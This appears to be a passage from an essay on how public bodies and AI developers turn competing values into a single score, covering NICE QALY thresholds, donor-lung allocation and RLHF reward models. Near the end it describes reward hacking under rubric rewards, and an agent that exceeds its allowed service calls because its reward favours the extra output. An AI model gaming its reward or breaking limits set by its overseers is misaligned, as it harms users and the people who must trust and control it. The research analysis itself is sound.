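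Since 2022, NICE has also given extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe diseases. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, explains that severity depends on how many QALYs patients stand to lose compared with healthy people. NICE multiplies the gain by 1.2 if they lose 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85% to 95% of what they could have expected, and by 1.7 above that. It uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, as these invented patients show:

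| Patient | QALYs expected if healthy | QALYs expected with the disease | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult | 10 | 1 | 9 (90%) | 1.2 |
| Young adult | 24 | 5 | 19 (79%) | 1.7 |
| Middle-aged adult | 18 | 8 | 10 (56%) | 1 |

At the top of the new range, NICE would accept £35,000 per QALY for the middle-aged adult, £42,000 for the older one and £59,500 for the young one. These steps have the same fault as the Commission's cut-off at age 18, because a tiny difference in estimated loss can raise the price NICE accepts by a fifth.

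Drug companies, patients and doctors can give evidence to the committees that appraise medicines, and can appeal against their recommendations. They can also dispute the method. The severity weights replaced extra weight for treatments at the end of life. *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, by the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, argues that some treatments have lost out as a result. NICE's board kept the weights but promised more research on what the public wants.

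Some of the most important choices are harder to see because they are made within the unit of measurement. In 2026 NICE consulted on a new set of public judgements about states of health. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes a test of the new values on 39 past decisions. Cancer medicines became more cost-effective, while medicines for other diseases that improved quality of life without extending it became less so. The medicines and the price of a QALY stayed the same, so the difference came entirely from the rate at which NICE exchanged quality of life for length of life within the QALY.

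### A single score for donor lungs

Donor lungs are scarce, so giving one to a patient means that another goes without. Until 2023, the US system offered most lungs to suitable candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor before offering them to anyone farther away. Like the traveller who compares times only when fares are equal, it gave strict priority to one value, putting proximity ahead of medical urgency. A dying patient just outside the 250-mile limit could lose a lung to a much healthier one just inside it.

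The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the system, replaced these boundaries with what OPTN (2021) calls a single composite allocation score. The Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) lists its two largest components, expected survival over one year without a transplant and over five years with one. The full score has 100 points:

| What counts | Maximum points |
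|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival on the waiting list) | 25 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which make matches harder to find | 15 (5 each) |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Ease of transporting the lung | 10 |

The points set exchange rates between these values. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, four fifths of the whole scale for urgency. If a child and an adult otherwise score the same, the adult gets the lung only if their urgency score is more than 20 points higher.

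To find the weights, the network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare the components two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after transplant, which is three times as important as easy transport. Her answers are consistent if she also says that urgency is six times as important as transport, which gives weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If she says four times instead, the method produces compromise weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%. She can call two components equally important, but she has no way to say that she cannot compare them. The method therefore produces exact weights even when her answers are inconsistent or her preferences have a gap.

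The network's lung committee considered the average survey answer alongside simulations of how many people would die under different weights, and then put its proposal out for public comment. It was sensible not to rely on the survey alone, because someone who says that urgency matters twice as much as survival has probably not pictured who would live and who would die as a result.

The early results are good. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the year before the change with the year after. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports in *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* that transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. This comparison cannot show how much of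 the improvement was due to the score, because the supply of usable lungs and medical practice may also have changed.

Other results are mixed. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that access seems to have improved for women and short candidates, but that people with blood type O remain at a disadvantage. Lungs also travel further, and more of them now go to patients out of the order set by the score.

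### The case for stating the rate

The main argument for publishing a rate is that a public body's spending decisions imply one even if it refuses to state it. Suppose a road agency spends $20 million for each death it prevents and a clinic programme spends $5 million. Moving $20 million from the roads to the clinics would allow one more death on the roads and prevent four through the clinics. Officials can see this gain by comparing what the two programmes spend to prevent a death, without knowing what a life is worth.

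In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving programmes in the United States and estimated that spending the same money differently could have saved about 60,000 more lives a year. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so nobody could have moved the money. Their objection weakens the estimate, but moving money from less to more cost-effective programmes would still save more lives.

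The consistency argument has two limits. It requires equal spending per death prevented only where the deaths are alike in every way that matters, and people may reasonably want to spend more to reduce a risk that a factory imposes on its neighbours than to reduce one that skiers choose. It also doesn't determine how much to spend, since an agency that used $5 million per death prevented everywhere would be as consistent as one that used $50 million.

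### What a price can distort

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people value different goods in different ways, criticised the pricing of safety. She argued that workers who take dangerous jobs are often trying to support a family and have few alternatives, so their wages do not show how much they value their lives. She also argued that people make different judgements as citizens deciding together which risks are acceptable than as consumers spending their own money.

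Defenders can reply that agencies also use surveys and apply one average figure to everybody, so protecting a poor worker's life counts as much as protecting anyone else's. Surveys do not fully answer Anderson's criticism, because what people say they would pay also depends on how much money they have. Her criticism is a good reason to treat $14 million as a policy that officials must defend, not as a discovery about the worth of a life. It is a weaker reason to abandon the figure, because the road agency would still have to decide how many guardrails to buy.

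Citizens can also override the figure. Hubbell and Krupnick note that in many cases the estimated costs and benefits cannot be the legal basis for a rule. According to the Commission's notice, Congress has sometimes waived the comparison of costs and benefits, most recently in Reese's Law, which protects children from swallowing button batteries. Citizens can therefore act on judgements of the kind Anderson had in mind through legislation, without having to present them as a higher price.

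*Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that putting deaths, illnesses, damaged landscapes and money on one scale can hide differences that officials need to know about, and that each kind of effect should be described separately. An agency can do this and also give a total. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it announced up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and 290,000 fewer lost workdays, along with net benefits of up to $46 billion. Sunstein later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama and became a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis, but his earlier criticism still applies when an agency publishes only the total.

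### How scoring changes what it measures

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, argues that turning different qualities into one quantity changes how people see those qualities and how they behave. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Federal planners tried to include the loss of the land in a comparison of alternatives. But the Yavapai regarded the land as part of who they were, and discussing compensation meant accepting the planners' view of it as property. The government eventually dropped the dam.

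Priority rules can also change how doctors treat patients. In 2018 the US system for donor hearts began giving high priority to patients on certain temporary heart pumps, because being on one was supposed to indicate how sick a patient was. Doctors then used those pumps much more often.

The heart system sorted patients into categories and did not add up a score, so the problem comes from any published rule that people can anticipate. Leaving the choice to doctors' discretion would not solve it, since doctors can also exaggerate to a colleague. Designers can choose measures that are harder to influence, watch for changes in treatment and revise the rule. This reply is adequate for hearts and lungs, where everyone accepts that the organs must go to someone. It does not address the objection of the Yavapai, who did not want to be part of the comparison at all. Officials could respect that objection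 only by removing the land from consideration.

### What makes an official rate acceptable

These numbers can be so far apart because they serve different purposes, and none of them has to be the true value of anything. HHS values a QALY at $726,000 if it discounts future years at 3%, and at $1,205,000 if it uses 7%. NICE's limit of £35,000 is less than a tenth of either. HHS estimates what people would pay for better health, while NICE has to consider what a limited budget can buy. If the health service in England paid the HHS rate for medicines, it would have much less money for other care, including nurses.

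A rate that suits a whole population may not suit one person. HHS values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, based on the median wage after tax. At that rate, journey B ranks above journey A, although many travellers would pay more to arrive sooner. The rate is reasonable for valuing the time millions of people must spend filling in a form, but a booking company should not use it to decide how one person travels.

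How the rate is set also matters, because people who disagree about the rate can still accept a fair procedure for setting it. NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold is a troubling case. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, the increase was the first formal one since NICE began in 1999. The announced aim was to improve conditions for drug companies, and OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* raises unanswered questions about the new threshold. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* proposed letting ministers set the threshold and no longer requiring NICE to consult on changes to its methods that follow from their instructions.

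Elected ministers are entitled to decide how much to spend on medicines, as NICE's chief executive said at the time. But the health service could spend the money on other care, which Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 produced an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, and the budget does not grow, a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY displaces more than two and a half QALYs for each one it provides. The patients who lose those QALYs are hard to identify and rarely take part in consultations. Ministers could defend the new rate as support for an industry, but they should then say how much health other patients lose as a result.

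Exceptions help when a score fits a case badly. Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* includes guidelines for a review board, which can give a patient a different score if doctors show that the usual calculation understates their need. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are difficult to develop and test. But £300,000 would buy more than eight QALYs at the ordinary limit, so the consistency argument applies to exceptions too. Whoever grants one should give a reason that would hold for the next similar case.

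Finally, someone has to check the results and be able to change the rate. The lung network revised its points for blood type in September 2023, just over six months after the score came into use, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. NICE's board monitors the average severity weight and has committed to investigate if it falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. By contrast, NICE left its main threshold unchanged for over two decades while prices nearly doubled. The real value of what it would spend on a year of health therefore fell by almost half, although nobody had decided to reduce it.

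## How reward models turn forced choices into scores

Chatbot developers usually fit a reward model, a machine-learning model that scores responses, to people's choices between pairs of responses. The fitting sets the trade-offs between values, and often no one has examined them. Nobody publishes how much honesty a chatbot should give up to be kinder, whereas NICE publishes what it will pay for a year of health, so critics can dispute that figure.

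### From two responses to one score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model, then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

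P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x) is the score of response x. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If x scores 1 point higher than the other response, its predicted share of the choices is about 73%, and at 2.2 points higher it is 90%. The fitted scores make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The model can represent an even split only by giving the two responses the same score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines people's preferences. Lambert similarly argues in *The Nature of Preferences* that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

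The last step turns differences in score into differences in behaviour. The penalty for drifting is usually a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If β is the weight on this penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of x over y = old odds × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. A smaller β gives the scores more weight. When β is 0.1, a score lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a lead of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

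### Where a gap disappears

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit law to become a professional clarinettist. Reply A is warm and encouraging, while reply B is blunt about how few clarinettists make a living. Reply A+ is reply A with a clumsy passage tidied up. The preferences of the people comparing the replies don't rank warmth against bluntness, so when they have to choose between B and either A or A+, they split evenly. The figures are invented, and each pair appears equally often.

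| Comparison | People's choices | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 90% for A+ | 76% for A+ |
| A+ or B | 50% for each | 64% for A+ |
| A or B | 50% for each | 64% for B |

No set of scores can match all the choices, because A+ would have to score 2.2 higher than A while both scored the same as B. The best fit is about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A.

People who were indifferent between A and B would have picked A+ over B about 90% of the time, as often as they picked it over A, and scores could have matched their choices exactly. So the choices contain evidence of a gap that nobody could report, but the developers lose that evidence when they fit the scores.

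Training then magnifies the error. With β at 0.1, the lead of 0.58 multiplies the odds of A+ over B by about 300. A chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before training would now give A+ more than 99% of the time, although people were evenly divided. With β at 1, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.8.

These scores keep the one clear preference, for A+ over A, so they are a completion, and the chatbot will not favour a clumsy reply over its improved version. The order of A and B is harder to defend because it depends on what else was in the data. Suppose the developers had included a clumsier version of A instead of the tidier one, with the same pattern of choices. A would then score 0.58 and B would still score 0, so A would rank above B rather than below it, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

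### Hidden context

An even split can also come from people whose preferences have no gaps, if half of them firmly prefer warm replies and the other half blunt ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning something that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is who made each choice, but it could also be a person's mood or the instructions they were following.

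Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the others. In the example, A+ wins 70% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and A wins 30%, so the fitted scores rank A+ first, B second and A third.

The Borda count, like other voting rules, ignores how much a person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it and 20% gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units. But four out of five choices favour responses that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

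Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. But they also prove that the order comes out right when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition, but a strong benefit to a minority does not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested for the problem in real data, using a public Anthropic dataset with two sets of choices, one based on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then measured how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

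| Training choices | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using a low estimate from a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, they trained a model that gives each response a distribution of possible scores, and judged the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A response that is helpful but dangerous has a wide distribution, so it gets a low score. This roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences with little loss of helpfulness.

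The distributions also showed that the data mixed two purposes, even though neither was labelled. In one version of the model, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A wide distribution is therefore a useful warning, but it does not show whether people disagree with each other or are individually conflicted. The low estimate used in training is also still a single number.

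### Differences that people overlook

People may also split evenly between two responses because they have missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the responses are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden". In a hidden case, one response is much better, but it takes effort to see why, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error.

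In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

default + attention × true difference in value

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are merely stretched or shrunk. Uneven attention can put them in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps Y and Z have the same layout, so readers easily notice what Z leaves out, while the merits of X take longer to find.

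| | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| Z | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

The majority is right about every pair, but Y gets the highest fitted score. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write like Y.

Collecting more choices of the same kind cannot fix this. Xing proves that choices alone do not separate true value from attention and defaults, because different combinations of the three produce exactly the same percentages. Even when attention is known, halving it means a developer needs about four times as many choices to establish which response is better. Giving people more time or better information may therefore help more than hiring more people.

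Xing also gives a simple test of whether any scores could fit. The log odds around any circle of comparisons must add up to zero. In the clarinet example, the step from A+ to A contributes 2.2, while the steps from A to B and from B back to A+ contribute zero. The total is 2.2, so no scores fit.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was circular. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create circles, so the result does not show that inattention was the cause.

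A single score per AI model fitted these votes very well, losing only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison after allowing for chance. This supports ranking whole AI models on one scale, but it is much weaker evidence about individual replies, because averaging over thousands of prompts can hide a gap between two replies to a single prompt. Xing also had to leave out ties, which made up 31% of the original votes and are where gaps would most likely appear.

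### Ties, reversals and disagreement

Some developers let people say that two responses are about the same. But that answer covers both people who are indifferent between the responses and people who can't compare them, and developers often discard it.

Slight preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses from chatbots that remember earlier conversations, using a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers therefore tested reward models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better. That is a sensible way to get a reliable test, but a reward model can do well on it and still be wrong about the hard cases.

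Disagreement between people often has an identifiable cause. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed because they wanted different lengths and formats, had different tastes, or held different views on when a chatbot should refuse. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same response often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. The average can then be a score that hardly anyone gave.

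Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators do the same. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

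Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers that reflect no preference, or giving them less weight. This makes sense for someone who rates a routine greeting differently every time. It is riskier when the topic matters, because a person who can't rank warmth against bluntness may also choose differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this to some extent by treating judgements people form on the spot as weak evidence rather than noise. A developer should still know when someone is torn between two replies, because it means either reply would be acceptable.

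They also accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, where people's preferences are stable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supports this. Its developers concede that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", but careful checking and clear instructions for annotators substantially improved their reward models on every benchmark they used. So some of what looks like a gap in people's preferences is probably poor data, but a forced choice gives developers no direct way to tell how much.

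### A fourth answer

The obvious remedy is to let people say that they cannot rank two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) work out how to learn from four answers in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They call two options incomparable when each is better on some objectives, so the label corresponds to a preferential gap and not to the stronger claim philosophers make when they call options incomparable.

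Each option has a separate value for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each, with a negative number if it is behind. Every answer has a strength:

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: κ + γ × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2

The probability of an answer is exp(its strength) divided by the sum of exp(strength) over all four answers. The constants α and κ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. With more than two objectives, the formula replaces |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 with the standard deviation of the leads times the square root of the number of objectives. With a single objective and only the first two answers, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

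The clarinet example shows what this adds. Suppose reply A leads B by 6 on warmth and trails it by 6 on candour, and that tidying up A adds 2 to both. Drago and colleagues' own test used α = 1, κ = 0 and γ = ½, which gives:

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| A and B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| A+ and B | 9% | under 1% | 3% | 87% |

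A+ is better than A, and the small improvement leaves it incomparable with B.

The extra answer makes fitting harder. For each recorded answer, the fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the penalty is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, a computer can reliably find the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, the penalty cannot be convex for all four answers if the model meets some modest requirements. These are that "equal" is the most likely answer when the options are level on everything, "incomparable" when each is far ahead on something, and a preference when one is far ahead on everything.

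With two objectives, a line of cases is enough to show why. Suppose that in each case one option gains exactly as much warmth as it loses in candour, and that all the penalties are convex.

1. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" is the likeliest answer, so its penalty stays below some ceiling. A convex curve that stays below a ceiling in both directions must be flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line.
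2. In the middle, "equal" is the likeliest answer, so its probability is above p, and p must be less than a half. Far out, the probability of "equal" is below p. Its penalty has therefore risen in both directions, and a convex curve that has begun to rise keeps rising without limit. The probability of "equal" falls to zero.
3. Far out, the two preference answers must then share the remaining 1 − p. Each is below p, and p is less than a half, so neither can be zero. Their penalties stay below a ceiling as well, so their probabilities are also the same everywhere.
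4. Three of the four probabilities never change, so the fourth cannot change either. But the probability of "equal" does change, which is a contradiction.

In practice, a computer may find a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues give an efficient method that avoids this problem for two objectives, but leave the case of three open.

With two objectives, perfect data identify both but leave unknown which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers, although the total value of each option is still known. Developers must also specify the number of objectives in advance.

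Drago and colleagues have tested the model only on a simulated agent moving around a 25-square grid. A computer program generated 5,000 comparisons using the model's own formula. With two objectives, reaching a target square and staying near the top row, the method recovered both well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, the method wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. They have not tested the model on people or on a chatbot's responses. People may well choose "incomparable" when they are bored or confused, as some survey respondents do with "don't know", and the four answers would not distinguish those cases from a real conflict.

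### Adding up rubrics

Many developers now give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, and ask which criteria a response meets instead of asking for one overall judgement. This keeps the values separate until a formula combines them. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the fraction of criteria that the response passes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a weighted version, which adds the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then divides by the total weight. According to *Focal Reward* (2026), existing methods rely mainly on weights that are uniform or fixed in advance.

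The weights are exchange rates between criteria, and a critic can at least read them. But the stated rates may differ from the effective ones. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a score reflecting their confidence. Suppose that meeting the first of three criteria typically raises the judge's score by 20 points, and meeting either of the others raises it by 5. With equal weights, a response that meets only the first criterion gains 20 points and beats one that meets only the other two, which gains 10. The first criterion counts four times as much as each of the others because the judge can more easily be sure about it, even though nobody chose that weighting.

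Equalising these gains made the rankings worse, partly because magnifying a criterion on which the judge is unsure also magnifies the judge's errors. In one test, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Fan and colleagues got better results by capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

Adding up scores also lets trivial successes make up for a serious failure. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has six equally weighted criteria, only one of which concerns when to seek urgent care. An answer that meets that criterion and one other scores 2 out of 6, while an answer that leaves out when to seek urgent care but meets the other five criteria scores 5.

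*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in a small language model trained on medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long, and urgent advice sometimes appeared only after two thousand characters.

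The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it, and added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, and the rubric score rose further, to 35.0. The new rule is clearly better than the plain sum, but the model still did worse on the key decisions than before any training. In writing and general conversation, AI judges that saw no rubric mostly preferred the model trained on the sum, so the damage was not universal.

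Other developers change the formula. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph to link criteria that depend on each other, so that they no longer count as separate items on a checklist. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues train on one group of criteria at a time and choose the next group by how well the model is doing. This removes the fixed weights, though the order of the groups and the training time for each still affect which values gain most.

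Developers also combine separate reward signals when they train AI judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that in 20% to 30% of cases where a judge picked the right response, its explanation was flawed. They therefore reward both the verdict and the explanation. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 if the explanation matches a human's. The result is a single score in which a good explanation can never make up for a wrong verdict. This works because everyone agrees that the verdict comes first. People have no such agreement about warmth and candour, so developers who combined those into one score would have to choose the priority themselves.

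## When one number is an acceptable stand-in

A developer who decides how much candour a chatbot should give up for warmth sets an exchange rate between the two that users may never have accepted. A grocery app that weighs price against quality also uses an exchange rate, but few shoppers would object to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the difference with an account of how people make decisions, and conclude that scalar rewards suit only some decisions and some kinds of AI system.

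### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

On this account, a decision has three stages. A shopper comparing two bottles of olive oil first evaluates them on each value separately: one is cheaper and the other tastes better. She then commensurates the values, combining these judgements into an overall ranking as far as she can. If she would pay £2 extra for the better taste and that oil costs only £1 more, she ranks it first. Finally, she decides, using a rule that picks an option even if her ranking has gaps. People often skip stages. For example, someone who has bought the same oil for years is relying on a comparison she made long ago.

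Values can be commensurated without adding up weighted scores. The shopper might put price strictly ahead of taste, or buy the best oil that costs no more than £8.

The case for scores in narrow settings then runs as follows:

1. A score can represent a person's preferences exactly only if she can rank every pair of options she faces.
2. She can usually do this if she is willing to commensurate the values at stake.
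3. People are usually willing in narrow settings that involve no sharp practical or moral dilemma. They know roughly how to weigh quality against cost in a shop, time against comfort on a trip, and correctness against length in a homework answer.
4. A bounded AI system applies the score only in that setting, so a poor score does limited damage.
5. A scalar reward is therefore suitable for a bounded system in a narrow setting.

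Step 3 is the weakest, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer it as a reasonable assumption rather than a finding. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives it some support, since people said there were only about 3% of pairs of simple gambles they could not rank. But those gambles were over a few dollars, and the result may not carry over to choices about groceries or homework.

The argument also requires more than a designer needs, since a score can choose well for someone who accepts a range of trade-off rates rather than a single one. The word "narrow" is little help in hard cases, because choosing which of two patients a doctor should see first sounds narrow, just as planning a trip does.

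Developers often don't make clear which setting a score is meant for. The people whose choices train a reward model usually judge one kind of goodness, such as how well a response follows instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that the resulting scores are unlikely to work in other settings. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Developers who have not said which values a score combines can hardly check where its trade-offs between those values stop applying.

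### Purpose, rates and who picks

Six separate conditions can do the work of the word "narrow", and a designer can check them one at a time.

The purpose has to be fixed, because an exchange rate between values makes sense only for a particular purpose. A commuter on an ordinary day has a fixed purpose, to reach the office. Maths homework, one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, may not have one. Spending 20 minutes working through hints is a drawback if a student wants to finish an exercise, but it is partly the point if she wants to learn. No single weight on time can serve both purposes, since even its sign may change.

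Everyone who gives up money or time also has to accept some common range of rates, even if nobody can name an exact one. When a traveller pays her own fare and spends her own time, only her own range matters. Suppose instead that her employer pays, and accepts $15 to $30 for each hour of her time, while she accepts $45 to $60. Journey B ($10 and 45 minutes) is then better at every rate the employer accepts, and journey A ($20 and 30 minutes) at every rate she accepts. A compromise of $40 lies outside both ranges. The company's travel policy may settle which rate applies, but it does so by the employer's authority and not because the two of them share a preference. The condition fails more completely when people refuse to put something on the scale at all, as the Yavapai did with their land.

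One rate can stand in for a range if the same option is best at every rate in the range. Otherwise, the person has to be content with any undominated option, meaning any option to which she prefers no other on offer. A traveller whose range is $30 to $50 an hour has good reason to be content with whichever journey the planner books, because at any rate in her range it costs at most $2.50 more than the other in fare and time combined.

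The young musician choosing between law and the clarinet may also have two undominated options. The proof about completions guarantees that a suitable score will never give her one career if she prefers the other. She would still object if a system chose for her. Her freedom to take either career doesn't give someone else the right to assign her one, and no calculation sets an upper limit on what she might lose.

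### Limits and untested options

Some considerations should limit which options are scored instead of being added to the score. Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair can take a $12 journey to a station that has only stairs, or a $20 journey of the same length to a station with a lift. A planner that adds a $5 penalty for stairs scores the first journey at $17 and recommends it, although she cannot leave the station. A planner that removes inaccessible journeys before scoring the rest avoids this. Rights and minimum standards therefore rule out using a single score only when the designer has not imposed them as limits.

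An AI agent needs limits even when its reward measures the task accurately. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that produces more useful work by making more calls to a service than its instructions allow. A reward that measures useful work perfectly would still favour breaking the limit. If someone raised the allowance, the same calls with the same result would be acceptable, so we can't tell from the result alone whether the agent did anything wrong.

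The researchers' remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty whenever the record of the agent's actions contains a violation. But the penalty is still part of the sum, so it deters violations only if the agent would, on average, lose more from the penalty than it could gain from a violation. If a violation earns 3 extra points and half of all violations appear in the record, the penalty has to be more than 6 points.

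A score can also fail when the system compares options nobody considered when setting the rate. Suppose the traveller gave a rate of $40 an hour while thinking about savings of 5 to 30 minutes. Her planner later compares a four-hour train for $150 with a night coach that costs $30 and takes six and a half hours. Including her time, the train costs $310 and the coach $290, so the planner books the coach, even though she never said what she would pay to avoid a night on one.

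This risk grows with the number of options a system can search. An option may rank first because it is good or because the score leaves out one of its faults, and a longer search finds more options of both kinds. A planner restricted to ordinary daytime services stays within the range the traveller considered, but an agent that can combine unusual tickets, move her meetings or persuade her to want a different trip goes beyond it.

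### One tie-break repeated many times

Suppose 10,000 people each have no preference between a job with more room to grow and a job closer to their family. If left alone, half would choose each job. An adviser that scores the first job at 0.51 and the second at 0.50 recommends the first to all 10,000. Each recommendation is defensible, but together they could empty a town. A homework helper that always solves equations by substitution, when elimination would work as well, has no comparable effect.

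Language models seem to lean the same way on questions like these. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset of posts on Reddit advice forums, including one about whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The models had to choose one of two options in each. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, both overall and in the career forum. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

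A weakness of the study is that GPT-4o labelled each option with a single main value, and options that offered growth may also have been better in other ways. So the models might have been right about many of those dilemmas. But a consistent lean across three developers' models is a reason to worry about cases where people could reasonably choose either option.

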